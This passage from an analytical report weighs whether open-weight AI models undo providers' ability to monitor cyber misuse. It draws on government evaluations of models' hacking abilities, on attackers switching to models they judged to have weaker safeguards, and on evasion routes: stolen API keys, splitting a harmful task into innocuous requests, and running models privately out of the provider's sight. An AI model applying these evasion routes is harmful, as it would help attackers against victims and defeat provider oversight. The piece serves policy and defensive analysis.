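The gap can also be much wider on the hardest tasks. The UK's AISI and the US's CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due for release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts,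 although nobody was defending the network.

A provider loses control over a type of attack once a downloadable model is good enough to carry it out, even if closed models are still well ahead. GTG-1002 used the Claude models available in September 2025. The downloadable model GLM-5.2 got as far on AISI's long simulated attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November. A group with enough hardware could therefore probably run a similar campaign today without sending Anthropic any requests. The simulations are easier than attacks on defended networks, but GTG-1002's campaign also failed against most of its targets.

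### Whether attackers move to weaker safeguards

Zhipu's behaviour suggests that strict safeguards can push people to other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil the hacking abilities of Claude Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. These models were also hosted, so their providers could still see the requests. A laboratory trying to copy the most advanced abilities also has less use for a downloadable model than an attacker might.

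Attackers have good reasons to stay with hosted models. Hosted services offer the strongest models and, as Chocron and colleagues note, spare operators the cost and engineering work of running their own. A stolen key also makes the service free to use. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. The group would hardly have gone to so much trouble if downloadable models had been enough.

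Open-weight models are cheaper for operators who pay. At the developers' advertised rates, AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 per run with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the cheapest, made less progress.

Monitoring hosted models is therefore valuable now mostly because it gains time. If open-weight models trail hosted ones by six months, an ability that only hosted models have in December will be downloadable by about June. AISI describes this period as time for defenders to prepare. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic used it that way in April, when it gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

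Safeguards may also lead attackers who would have been caught misusing a hosted model to use a private one instead. The provider then loses the evidence it could have used to warn victims. Nobody knows how often this happens.

### The case for releasing weights

Open weights solve some of the privacy problems that led Anthropic and OpenAI to build their new monitoring systems. A hospital can run a model in its own building without sending patient data to a provider. AISI also values open weights for adapting models to particular tasks and for safety research that requires access to a model's internals.

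Competition is another benefit of open models. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, the cost of matching GPT-4's performance fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in about three years, and Mozilla attributes much of the fall to open models. Mozilla campaigns for such models, but OpenAI and Google, which sell closed ones, were also among 235 companies that signed a letter against restrictions on open models, @IT reports.

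Defenders have also needed open-weight models. When hosted models refused to analyse the July attack on Hugging Face, its staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* quotes the company's advice to have such a model ready before an incident. Running the model locally avoids refusals and keeps the attacker's data and any stolen credentials from leaving the organisation. Nvidia cited the case when it launched an alliance to promote open security tools, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Prior approval through a provider's verification programme might also have prevented the refusals, but the data would still have gone to the provider.

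Supporters can add that only the extra risk from a release should count against it. Attackers already have stolen keys, public hacking tools and earlier open-weight models, so another model of similar ability changes little. This is the right comparison, but it supports a release less when the model has abilities that earlier downloadable models lacked. Kumari reports that on one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of tasks, while GLM-5.2 never did. The comparison should also include how long an attacker can keep using a model. An attacker can use downloaded weights indefinitely, while a stolen key may give access to a better model for a few weeks.

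Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good, and said his company had never advocated banning them. He disputed the letter's claim that openness necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and argued that rigorous testing before release should determine whether a model adds risk. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the processors that run open ones.

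### What could replace some of the lost control

Companies that rent out computers could verify the identity of customers who want enough processors to run the largest models. Such orders are expensive and fairly unusual, so these checks would affect fewer people than checks on every chatbot user. They would miss anyone who owns the hardware, uses a smaller model or rents in a country without the same rules. Knowing who a customer is also doesn't show the company what the model is doing. Inspecting customers' data to find out would remove one of the main reasons for running a model privately, and confidential computing can prevent such inspection.

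Testing a model before its weights are released is valuable because the developer can still change its release plans. Kimi K3 launched as a hosted model on 16 July 2026, with its weights due by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their test results on 23 July. They found that the safeguards had not stopped the model from attempting offensive operations, but they had no power to delay the release. Zhipu also launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted model first and planned about two weeks of safety evaluation and hardening before publishing the weights, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Anthropic's later results suggest that the hardening did little against simple techniques.

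A longer hosted period would let the developer watch for real misuse before making the model permanently available. Two weeks is very short for this, since Anthropic may have needed that long to detect GTG-1002. @IT reports that the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights is growing, but increasingly for commercial reasons.

Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's safeguards, or its lack of a dangerous ability, survive later changes to the weights. If it worked reliably, it would address the weakness of ordinary refusals. Hacking is a particularly difficult case because finding a flaw and fixing it take much of the same knowledge. AISI includes training methods among several strategies that could reduce the risk, especially in combination, but says that none guarantees safety. Even perfect tamper resistance would not alert anyone when an attacker split a harmful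 task into requests the model would answer.

A target's own defences can work whichever model the attacker uses. Anthropic notes that none of the cyber operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen credentials and phishing, and exploited systems without the latest security updates. Organisations can guard against all of these. Hugging Face detected and removed its intruder without knowing whose model was involved.

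Organisations that run their own models also have to stop intruders from using them. *Living Off the LLM* (Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues, 2025) recommends logging prompts and responses with user identities and times, filtering suspicious requests, limiting the model's tools, and raising alerts when the volume or hours of use are unusual. Providers use many of the same controls, but an organisation can apply them only to its own copy of the model.

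Open weights shift defensive work from a few providers to every possible victim. A provider that bans an operator may protect targets the operator has not yet chosen, whereas a clinic that updates its servers protects mainly itself and its patients. The work is also becoming more urgent. In October, Epoch AI reported using GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but the updates had not yet reached users.
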